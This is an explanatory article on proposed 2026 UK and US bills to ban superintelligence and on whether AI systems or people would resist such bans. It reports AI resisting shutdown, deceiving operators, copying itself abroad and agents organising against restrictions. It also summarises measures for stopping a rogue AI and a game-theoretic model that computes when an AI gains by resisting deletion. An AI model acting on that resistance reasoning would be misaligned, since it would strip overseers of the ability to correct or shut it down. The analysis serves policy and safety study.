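# Banning artificial intelligence by national law: whether a prohibition would hold, and whether AI systems and the people around them would resist it

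## What a national ban on AI would prohibit, and who could resist it

A national ban on artificial intelligence (AI) is one country's law against building, running or owning some class of AI system. No country appears to have enacted one against advanced AI as of early October 2026, but in September 2026 lawmakers in the United Kingdom and the United States proposed bills to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills to fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. Opponents argue that one country's law cannot stop work elsewhere, and that a country that stops alone gives up its lead. Some writers also expect that AI systems, or people attached to them, would fight a ban.

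Once a national ban on AI took effect, officials would have to decide which systems it covers, find out who can switch them off, and work out what to do about copies. Whether they could enforce the ban for years is a separate question from whether people or AI systems would resist it. A ban could collapse without resistance because developers quietly moved abroad, or it could hold despite furious opposition.

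### What there is to switch off

Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model produces useful output. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, this takes tens of thousands of chips and weeks or months. The finished weights are stored in a file. Running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it takes far fewer chips. A single server can run a large model, and a laptop can run a small one.

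A training run is fairly easy to stop because it needs a big building, a great deal of electricity and a staff. A developer who has to halt it halfway has no finished model, though saved intermediate versions would let the run resume later. A finished model is much harder to get rid of, because copying the weights leaves the original intact and even a large model fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall those copies even if ordered to. Where a developer keeps the weights private, a government could end public access by ordering the company and the cloud firms that host its model to shut the service down, but somebody might still have a copy.

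ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the UK bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, with this difficulty in mind. It requires a court that convicts someone of a main offence to order the forfeiture and destruction of the model weights, including partially trained models, along with "any copy, derivative, or backup". Officials can enforce the order only against copies they find. The draft lets inspectors enter premises but not private homes, so police would presumably have to use their ordinary powers to search a home computer for weights.

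An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Model weights stored on a drive do nothing, so any attempt by an AI system to copy itself, mislead its operator or interfere with a shutdown has to happen during inference, while the model is running, with whatever tools and passwords it has at that moment. An official who stops every running copy has removed the AI system's own means of resisting, even if the weights survive and a person can start it again later.

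### Four scopes of ban

"Banning AI" can mean at least four things, and they do not threaten the same parties.

The widest ban would outlaw all AI. Legal definitions of AI can be very broad. ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or surroundings in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. A ban using that definition would probably cover spam filters and software that reads medical scans, and almost every business and household would lose something. Neither of the September bills attempts a ban this wide. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, described AI in general as vital for defence, science and the economy, and wanted to prohibit only swarms of autonomous systems that no human could control.

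A ban on frontier development forbids training more capable models but leaves existing ones in service. Lawmakers could set a compute threshold, a legal limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, or they could restrict data center construction. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator who later co-sponsored the US superintelligence bill, took the second approach in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). Such a law would hurt AI developers, their investors and chipmakers, while users would keep the systems they already have.

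A ban on superintelligence alone would be narrower still. It would target systems that do not exist yet, at least on the usual understanding of the word. If the ban works, the systems best able to resist it will never be built, so any resistance by AI would have to come from lesser systems that the law does not prohibit. The immediate losers would be the companies that have made superintelligence their goal and any government that hopes to have it first.

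Only a ban on running existing models would take away something people already use and might shut down an AI agent in the middle of a task. Legislators in the UK and the United States have proposed milder measures. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes an amendment by Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, that would give the UK a last-resort means to halt a runaway system before it damages critical infrastructure. In the United States, members of both parties sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. These measures deal with an emergency in one system, whereas a general ban on operating AI models would affect every customer at once.

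The fear that AI systems and their users would resist best fits this last kind of ban, which is not the stated aim of either September bill. The bills could still cover existing models, depending on how their terms are defined.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent, sponsors the US bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September, when it still had no number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet on government technology, says they introduced it on 3 September. But that day's press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats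 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

The definition is less clear and matters more. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human thinking in a broad range of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The later press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrows the first test to AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains" and omits the clause on easy modification. MeriTalk reported the "match or exceed" wording in its coverage of the September 3 announcement.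 The sponsors may have narrowed the bill in the three weeks between the announcement and the release, or the release may just abridge it. Courts would apply the words of the statute, and neither the summary nor the release has any legal force.

The ban's scope depends on which of the two wordings applies. If the test is whether a system matches people on a broad range of tasks, a prosecutor could argue with some force that the best models of 2026 already do. The law would then cover products in daily use, and their owners would have to destroy them. The same models are much more likely to be legal if a system must exceed people across most domains to be banned. The modification clause is also uncertain, since a model could be lawful when its developer releases it and unlawful once somebody finds a cheap way to improve it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and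 spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs, which suggests that he has the narrower reading in mind.

Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules in force. Developers would then have to file plans with the department before they build, and get its approval before they release anything to the public. Roll Call also reports that the bill would prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Taken literally, the ability to deceive humans covers any chatbot that can write a convincing falsehood. The sponsors presumably mean something stronger, but which systems are banned would depend heavily on how the statute and the department's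 rules define it.

An individual who breaks or tries to get around the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution, meaning the company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business. The department would "supervise" the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, from other systems. Supervision implies that someone else does the work, most likely the developer, which has the access and expertise but may also face dissolution under the same law.

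Sanders argues for the bill on the grounds that the heads of AI companies admit they do not fully understand their own technology, and that letting them continue is irresponsible. He could point to a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. The main objection is that China would carry on while the United States paused. Sanders replied in an Associated Press interview, carried in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that the same could happen again. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

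The bill has poor prospects in a Congress with a Republican majority, and President Trump opposes the idea. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in the same week he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He seemed, however, to be using the word as a new name for AI in general.

### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

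Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the British bill on 8 September. Unlike the American definition, its definition of superintelligence depends on the threat a system poses to the state, not on how the system compares with human intelligence. In ControlAI's draft, an AI system counts as superintelligent if it could gravely harm British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill's definition, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), follows the draft almost word for word. It would exclude a brilliant scientific assistant that posed no threat to the state, but might cover a program that could only disable police networks.

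The draft's offences cover more than building superintelligence. It would be a crime to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly, or to help someone else do so, and helping includes work designed to materially improve certain "precursor skills". The draft lists four of these: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. If a developer's model did get materially better at one of them, the law would presume that there was a substantial risk of creating superintelligence, and the developer would have to rely on a court finding that it took proper care. General improvements in AI agents tend to make them better at hacking, so a ban aimed only at superintelligence could slow much of frontier development.

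The draft makes automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors, a separate offence. It treats a system as autonomous only if no person has specified or approved its objectives and methods before each material stage, so a laboratory whose staff approve each stage in advance would stay within the law. The draft does not say how closely staff would have to review a stage before approving it.

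The main offences carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines if they carry on. A person accused of intentional development cannot argue in defence that the work was meant to do good or that it followed a voluntary safety code. The ban also binds the Crown, so British government bodies could not build a superintelligence.

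Under the draft, the Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice telling a company to stop an activity or stop using a system. If a precursor skill came near a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could also give an emergency direction for up to six months, renewable, even to a company that had broken no law. A preservation notice would forbid the company to delete anything relevant to an investigation, and destruction would come only after a conviction. The weights could therefore sit intact in storage for months or years between the order to stop and the order to destroy, and in that time the operators of a banned system, or anyone able to steal from them, could make a copy. The drafters seem to have expected trouble of some kind, since ministers would have to keep plans for the appearance of a superintelligent system, with roles for the armed forces and the police,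 and rehearse them every six months.

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which an individual legislator introduces without government backing, and few of these become law. Parliament has scheduled its second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considers the bill unlikely to get much further. More than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government answered that a ban is not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, but Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

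### Who could resist

Resistance covers any act meant to defeat a ban, from lawful protest and lobbying to evasion, sabotage and violence. Five kinds of party might resist, and they differ widely in what they stand to lose and what they could do about it.

**AI systems.** A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, might work against its own shutdown if shutdown got in the way of those goals. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this risk central to his argument for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He writes that a superintelligent AI could improve itself, replicate itself and resist being shut down, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. This is a prediction about machines that nobody has built, but researchers can test existing models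 by telling them to stop and observing what they do.

**Agent communities** are groups of AI agents that exchange messages and can act together. This section treats them separately because stopping one agent leaves the others running. Sanders' office argued for the US bill by quoting messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another in July, including "We should obey collective". The messages are evidence that agents can organise against a company's restrictions, but none of those quoted is about a law or a government that wants to switch the agents off.

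**User communities.** People who are attached to an AI system or advocate on its behalf can form groups. They can vote, go to court and, where the weights are public, keep a private copy running. A ban on superintelligence or new training runs would not take away anything they now have, so they would become serious opponents only if the law covered models already in use.

**Companies and researchers** have the most to lose under either bill and the most ways to respond, since they can lobby, sue, move abroad or hide what they are doing. They are also badly divided. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill on the ground that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, also wants a ban. The heads of Anthropic,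 OpenAI and xAI have called for a slower pace, which Miotti dismisses as useless against the threat of extinction. Casar reports that some people in the industry object to any mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The British draft tries to use such divisions by giving immunity to whistle-blowers who act in good faith and lighter treatment to offenders who inform on others before an investigation reaches them, so an executive who planned to hide a set of weights would have to trust every engineer who knew about it.

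**Other states.** A foreign government can defeat the purpose of a national ban without breaking it. The British draft does not criminalise work carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a developer could avoid it by moving everything to a willing host country. Both bills therefore call for an international agreement, and the American one adds export controls, which would give other countries a reason to object. Browne thinks Britain should ban superintelligence at home first and then gather a coalition, since no state has an interest in a technology that would strip it of sovereignty. Trump told the same United Nations meeting that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and a government that believes this has a strong reason to keep building. Miotti, whose organisation wrote one of the bills and advised on the other, said in remarks reported by Mynet that a national law does not solve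 the problem of superintelligence developed elsewhere.

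## How the imagined conflict unfolds after a ban

The fear that a ban on AI would end in conflict depends on a chain of six events. No single author describes all six, so the chain below combines parts of a Victorian novel, a computer scientist's prediction of world war and several recent policy scenarios. It assumes a ban on running existing models, the kind of ban most likely to provoke resistance. The chain is not a forecast, and each step leads to the next only under certain conditions.

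1. A government announces the law and the date on which it takes effect. The delay gives honest operators time to wind down and everyone else time to prepare. For the story to continue, officials have to know who runs the banned systems, and no court or new government can suspend the law before the date arrives.

2. Officials order operators to switch off the systems and delete the weights. Large companies would find this hard to ignore, since everyone knows where their data centers are. The next step needs people who have a copy, or can make one before the deadline, and who want it badly enough to risk prosecution. It also needs a country that will take the companies in.

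3. Some companies move abroad, and some users keep copies at home. Up to this point people have done all the resisting. For an AI system to join them, a surviving copy has to be running with tools and network access, it has to pick up the news that someone means to remove it, and it has to be disposed to act on that.

4. Some AI systems act to avoid removal. They might deceive their operators about whether they have stopped, copy themselves to other machines or recruit people to help. Formal models can suggest when a system would gain by this, and experiments can test whether existing models try it. The state will respond only if somebody notices, and it will need drastic measures only if pulling the plug at one site doesn't work.

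5. The state answers with raids, network cuts and wider powers. This stays a domestic matter unless the effects cross a border, for instance because copies are running on foreign servers or because a network cut disrupts a neighbour's banks.

6. Other states enter the conflict. They may shelter the exiled companies, retaliate for damage to their own networks, or mistake the actions of an AI system for an attack by a rival. Whether this leads to war would depend a great deal on how quickly governments could work out who had done what.

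Only step 4 requires an AI system to resist. A ban could lead to police raids and a diplomatic quarrel over exiled companies even if every model did as its operators told it.

### Butler's civil war and de Garis's world war

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel that grew out of his 1863 New Zealand newspaper article "Darwin among the Machines", follows a traveller who finds a hidden country where machinery is illegal. Four or five centuries before he arrives, a professor writes a book arguing that machines will eventually replace humanity. The professor concedes that the machines of his day have little consciousness, but he thinks they are developing so much faster than animals and plants that it is safer to stop them early. The book persuades the Erewhonians to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years and forbid all further improvements. They choose that cutoff after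 years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle used by washerwomen, which they decide to destroy as well.

In the novel, the civil war comes after the ban. A reaction against the ban nearly succeeds, and "machinists" and "anti-machinists" fight for many years in a war said to halve the population. The anti-machinists win, crush all opposition and burn the engineers' workshops and treatises. They use machines to fight the war because a faction of professors insists on using every known improvement in weaponry until it is over.

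In *Erewhon*, the machinists are people and no machine fights. Butler hints at two reasons people might go to war over a ban. The one serious reply to the professor's book treats machines as detachable human limbs, so that a man with a spade has a longer arm. Anyone who believed that would see the ban as an injury to himself. The professor also admits that a sudden end to steam power would bring anarchy, as if the population had doubled with no extra food. Both points concern machines that people already depend on, so neither would apply to a ban on systems that nobody has built.

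The Erewhonian ban also lasts. Once people have calmed down, scholars dig up fragments and hidden machines to work out what they were for, but don't intend to use them again. When the traveller arrives with a watch, the authorities are lenient because nobody has broken the law in living memory.

*The Artilect War*, by Hugo de Garis, sets the fighting in the late twenty-first century. De Garis wrote the paper while directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, and he had been writing about the subject since his 1990 essay *The 21st. Century Artilect*. An artilect, short for artificial intellect, is a machine with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. "Cosmists" want to build artilects and regard the work almost as a religion. "Terrans" want to prevent it because artilects might exterminate humanity. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects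 by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans count them as enemies.

As household robots get smarter every year, political parties form around the question. Then people start assassinating company heads and burning robot factories. The Terrans reason that they must strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would certainly lose. They seize the world government that de Garis expects by mid-century and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists have been following the Terrans' arguments and arming themselves. They fight back, and billions of people die.

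A coup and a purge start the war de Garis imagines, and an ordinary legal ban plays no part in it. Both armies are human, and the early violence targets the people building the machines. A supporter of a ban could argue that a peaceful law, passed early, would leave the Terrans no reason to strike. An opponent could answer that committed Cosmists would see such a law as the first move against them and prepare accordingly. The paper is consistent with either argument, because de Garis never considers what would happen if a legislature simply voted to ban the machines.

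His evidence for the war is thin. He gets his figure of billions of deaths by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars picked for their size are weak evidence of a trend, and past death tolls can't show that people will fight over AI. He also reports that when he asks audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually split about evenly, or 60 to 40 one way or the other. He expects the even split to make the war more bitter. But he adds that most people, himself included, feel strongly pulled both ways, and people who feel that way seem unlikely to go to war over the question.

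### Policy scenarios that start somewhere else

Recent scenarios describe the later steps in more detail, but they begin with a dangerous AI system already at large. The closest to the chain is "Decentralised mayhem", one of the endings in *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each from CFG, a European think tank. In it, an American company publishes the weights of a powerful agent in late 2027, with safeguards meant to stop anyone from retraining it for crime. By December a research collective has broken the safeguards without making the model less capable. Criminals use the uncensored versions to hack retailers, logistics networks and town governments. People protest in several capitals, but nobody can recall the weights. When attackers compromise thousands of American servers, the authorities shut down the infected machines, which contains the breach but causes billions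 in collateral damage.

The United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations only in response to the harm, and the law can do nothing about copies already in circulation. The crowds are angry with the AI industry, so no movement of users forms to defend their models. The story ends well short of war, with permanent cyber defence and small businesses that resent paying AI companies for protection.

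Tehilla Shwartz-Altshuler's *Response to 'Pause AI' Open Letter* (2025) describes a fictional 13-day crisis. A start-up builds a system to influence what people do in particular places, and tests it by inciting people in a Paris suburb to demonstrate. The system escapes control and keeps inciting people with personalised messages and faked voices of relatives until riots break out in hundreds of cities. About 80 million people take part and about 200,000 die. The head of the CIA first blames China, Russia or both. Google and other technology companies then close the cloud accounts the system is using, along with many belonging to factories and schools, and the violence subsides within a day.

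The shutdown works in Shwartz-Altshuler's story because the system depends on commercial cloud accounts that a handful of companies can close. In CFG's story, the weights are on machines all over the world and nobody can retrieve them. This difference would probably affect the severity of the raids and network cuts in step 5 more than the AI's cleverness would. The CIA director's wrong guess illustrates a risk in step 6, where a government that mistook a runaway system for a foreign attack might retaliate against an innocent country.

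Some exercises start later still. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants in four runs of an exercise played senior US officials advising on the response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Because the attack is the premise, the exercise could help officials rehearse a response but gives no reason to think that AI agents would attack. Both that exercise and the study of countermeasures below come from RAND, an American research organisation. The Washington Times (2025) reported a similar warning from RAND, that an AI able to "break out of the box" might act on its own and, in a nightmare scenario, resist being turned off. The warning described something policymakers should prepare for, without an estimate of how likely it was.

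### Last-resort measures against an AI out of control

Search warrants would not be enough to stop an AI system that had spread to computers around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI threatened human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government. He excluded local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, which a government enforcing a ban would presumably try first.

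One option is to set off nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At full strength, around 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would produce 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could be enough to destroy small components. But buildings greatly weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded.

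Each warhead's pulse is also strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Nobody can be sure how the pulses would affect real equipment without trying it. The detonations might wreck power grids, which would hurt the people fighting the AI as well as the AI itself, and other nuclear states could easily mistake them for a first strike. Vermeer doubts the option is viable.

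Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but he doesn't expect it to work well either. A government could try to stop the big network operators from exchanging the routes that traffic follows, but it would have to control nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States. The domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

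Physically disconnecting the internet has a similar problem. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than a thousand exchange points, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to help. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, organising the search without the internet while financial systems, traffic control and public safety services were failing.

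The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would track down the rogue system's copies and delete them. The hunter could have whole data centers to itself, which would give it an advantage over a rogue AI that had to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to succeed than the other measures, but nobody has built them, and a hunter independent enough to win might also be too independent to control.

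A country that had banned advanced AI would have trouble using this last option. Like Butler's anti-machinists, it would have to keep some of the forbidden technology to enforce the ban. The British draft binds the Crown, so it might not allow the government to build such a weapon.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective. He recommends that governments plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent such a crisis. He mentions shutting down AI development as one way to prevent it but does not compare it with others, such as safety research. Supporters of an early ban can fairly cite him, since a late ban would have to rely on these tools. His conclusion doesn't apply to a system that runs in a few known buildings, where an engineer can cut the power.

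### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show that one event could lead to another without anything impossible happening in between. Writing one out also exposes assumptions that are easy to miss. CFG's story, for example, depends on someone removing the safeguards without damaging the model. If that is impossible, the crime wave it describes would be much smaller. CFG offers its scenarios to help policymakers test their plans against a range of futures, and chose them partly because they were thought-provoking.

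A scenario can't show how likely its sequence of events is. Detail makes a story easier to believe, but every extra event that has to happen makes the whole less probable. Suppose each step had an 80 per cent chance of leading to the next. Once a government had announced the law, the chance of reaching step 6 would be 0.8 to the power of five, or about 33 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance at each step, it would be about 3 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures. The chance of some kind of conflict would be higher than the chance of this exact sequence, because human resistance alone could lead to the raids and draw in other states.

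### The ban that passes quietly

Almost nothing happens in the rival scenario, which may be why people seldom write it down. A government passes a ban on developing superintelligence that takes effect in a year. The leading companies have offices, bank accounts and executives who don't want to go to prison, so they cancel their largest training runs and move the staff to other projects. Most researchers want to publish their work and hold respectable jobs, so few go underground. Existing chatbots stay online because the law doesn't cover them, though users may notice that new versions have stopped getting much better. The law doesn't require any running system to be shut down, so AI systems have no shutdown to resist.

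Investors would still lose a lot of money. CFG's ending "A bright winter" suggests how this might look, although in that story progress stops because the technology reaches its limits. AI shares plunge, and start-ups fold or turn to consulting. Meanwhile, tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants and digital companions, and the slower pace gives most of them time to adapt.

The comparison fails in one important way, because a technology that hits its limits does so for everyone, and nobody gains by carrying on. Under a national ban, a laboratory in another country could keep going and show people at home what they were missing. The quiet version therefore needs foreign developers to stop too, or at least not to pull far ahead. It also needs a narrow definition, since under the wider wording of the Sanders–Casar bill the order to switch off might cover products in daily use.

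Even if the ban started quietly, it might not last. Companies could relabel forbidden research as product improvement, and inspectors could lose their funding once the public stopped worrying. If a foreign laboratory pulled ahead, the government would have to choose between relaxing the law and trying to stop the laboratory. Trying to stop it could start an international conflict, even if no AI system had resisted the ban.

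## Theory: when an AI system would gain by resisting a ban

Whether an AI system would gain by resisting a ban depends on how much it would lose by complying and how likely resistance would be to succeed. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, combines these in one calculation. The calculation assumes a system with definite goals and sound judgement, and real systems may behave quite differently.

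In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, present what they believe is the first formal model of a conflict between humans and advanced AI. They ask how the two sides would treat each other under present law, which makes an AI system its owner's property and gives it neither rights nor duties. The model covers future systems of roughly human ability that can plan, anticipate what people will do and pursue goals that conflict with their owners'. The systems don't have to be conscious, because the model concerns only their behavior.

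### Why both sides attack

Humans and AI each choose between attacking the other side and ignoring it. In this table the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If both attack, the fighting destroys most of what they were fighting over, and each side gets 1000. If only one attacks, it takes everything that survives, which is worth 5000, and the other side gets nothing. If both hold back, each gets 3000, and their total of 6000 is the highest in the table.

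If humans attack, the AI gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. The AI should therefore attack whatever it expects humans to do. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1000 each, when they could have had 3000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result is the same for any payoffs in the same order.

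Salib and Goldstein define a human attack broadly, as anything that stops an AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. Even a software company retiring a faulty AI product would count, because a system with an unfinished goal loses just as much whether an engineer or a soldier switches it off. A national ban that orders operators to delete running systems would therefore be an attack on every system it covers, while a ban only on building new systems would not, since it leaves existing ones alone.

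The model also treats every attack as an attempt to win permanently, because an opponent that survives might regroup. This leaves out milder responses to a ban. For example, an AI system could hide one copy of itself on a foreign server, which would break the law without trying to overthrow anybody. It would probably risk less than a system that attacked, and gain less. The table is more useful for explaining why a conflict might escalate than how it would begin.

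### Penalties, and how much a system has to lose

Legislators usually deter people by threatening them with punishment, as both September bills do. Salib and Goldstein argue that no penalty can deter an AI system that already expects humans to destroy it. If the system expects to be deleted even if it complies, threatening to delete it for resisting gives it no reason to comply.

The following calculation uses their payoffs, though they don't make it themselves. Suppose resistance succeeds with probability *p*, and that success is worth 5000 to the AI, failure is worth 0, and complying is worth a guaranteed amount, *c*. Resisting is then worth 5000 × *p* on average, so the AI gains by resisting when *p* is greater than *c*/5000. If complying means deletion, *c* is 0 and any chance of success is enough. If complying is worth 1500, the AI needs a better than 30 per cent chance of success, and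 if it is worth 3000, better than 60 per cent.

A government that wants less resistance can make resistance less likely to succeed, or make compliance less harmful to the AI. The obvious way to do the second is to give AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted or have their goals altered. Salib and Goldstein test this in a game where humans can exploit the AI without destroying it, and the AI can attack or obey. If the AI obeys, its payoff is 1500 and the humans' is 3500. Attacking would give it only 1000, so it obeys. Humans keep exploiting it because leaving it alone would give them only 3000.

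The arrangement is safe only while humans exploit the AI, because if they became more generous and left it alone, it could get 5000 by attacking them. The arrangement is also fragile. Humans have 5000 to divide when the AI obeys, and they must give it more than 1000 to make obeying worthwhile while keeping more than 3000 themselves. If a one-sided attack were slightly more destructive and yielded 3999 instead of 5000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but humans who gave the AI 1000 would have only 2999 left. They would do better to leave it alone, and it would then attack. With the other payoffs unchanged, weak protections can work only if a one-sided attack yields more than 4000. Nobody could measure the real stakes precisely enough to know whether they exceeded that threshold.

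Even if humans promised an AI system enough to make accepting a ban better for it than resisting, the system might not believe them. Treating it better would use resources that humans could keep for themselves, so they would always have a reason to break the promise. They would have a stronger reason if they expected AI to become more powerful, since they may prefer to strike while they can still win.

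### Rights to trade as an alternative to prohibition

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AI systems make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. They point out that corporations already have these rights, although nobody thinks a corporation is conscious. A contract would let an AI system trade a vaccine design for computing time and trust that it would get the time. If the system had no property rights, its owner could confiscate the proceeds, and if it couldn't sue, the other party could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted bad terms.

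A contract in which humans and AI promised not to attack each other would be useless, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But many small trades can add up to more than an attack would gain. In the model, each exchange gives both sides 3, so after 1667 exchanges each has more than the 5000 it could have seized. Rights also make penalties possible, because a fine can deter an AI system that owns something.

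Salib and Goldstein cite research on people as evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but the people on both sides of those conflicts had similar needs and lifespans and could not copy themselves.

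Even in the solved game, mutual attack remains a stable outcome alongside peaceful trade, because a side that expects an attack gets 1000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. Both sides therefore need a reason to expect peace. Salib and Goldstein think the law could supply one by giving everyone the same expectations.

The prospect of a ban would undermine those expectations. The result depends on trade having no fixed end. If a law sets a date for deletion, one more exchange on the last day is worth 3, while a successful attack is worth up to 5000. Both sides can foresee this, so each has a reason to attack the day before, and by the same reasoning the day before that. Even an uncertain ban could give them a reason to attack. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each exchange that a new law will end all trade, the two sides can expect 1000 exchanges on average, worth 3000, which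 is less than the 5000 an attack could bring. Trade would be worth more than 5000 only if the chance were below 0.06 per cent.

A country would therefore struggle to offer AI systems the safety of trade while debating whether to delete them. But Salib and Goldstein also say that a law forbidding the creation of dangerous systems until researchers know how to make them safe "might be wise, if feasible". They see political, practical and international barriers to such a law, and their article addresses what to do if development continues anyway. Someone could consistently support an early ban on building such systems and still want trading rights for any that got built.

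### Copies abroad and weights in storage

An AI system that complies with a national ban may still keep something it values. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only aim is to discover prime numbers. If its copies in another country are still finding primes, it loses much less by being deleted at home. An archived copy might also be worth something to it, depending on the chance that someone will run it again. If the AI puts that chance at 10 per cent and values a restart at 3000, then *c*, the value of complying, is 300, and it gains by resisting only if its chance of success is above 6 per cent.

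Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists, partly because models in some tests had behaved badly when they faced replacement. A ban could override this promise by requiring the destruction of backups, as the British draft does after a conviction. Legislators who wanted the benefit of preservation would have to provide for it in the law, perhaps with a sealed public archive, which would have to be guarded against people who wanted to restart the models.

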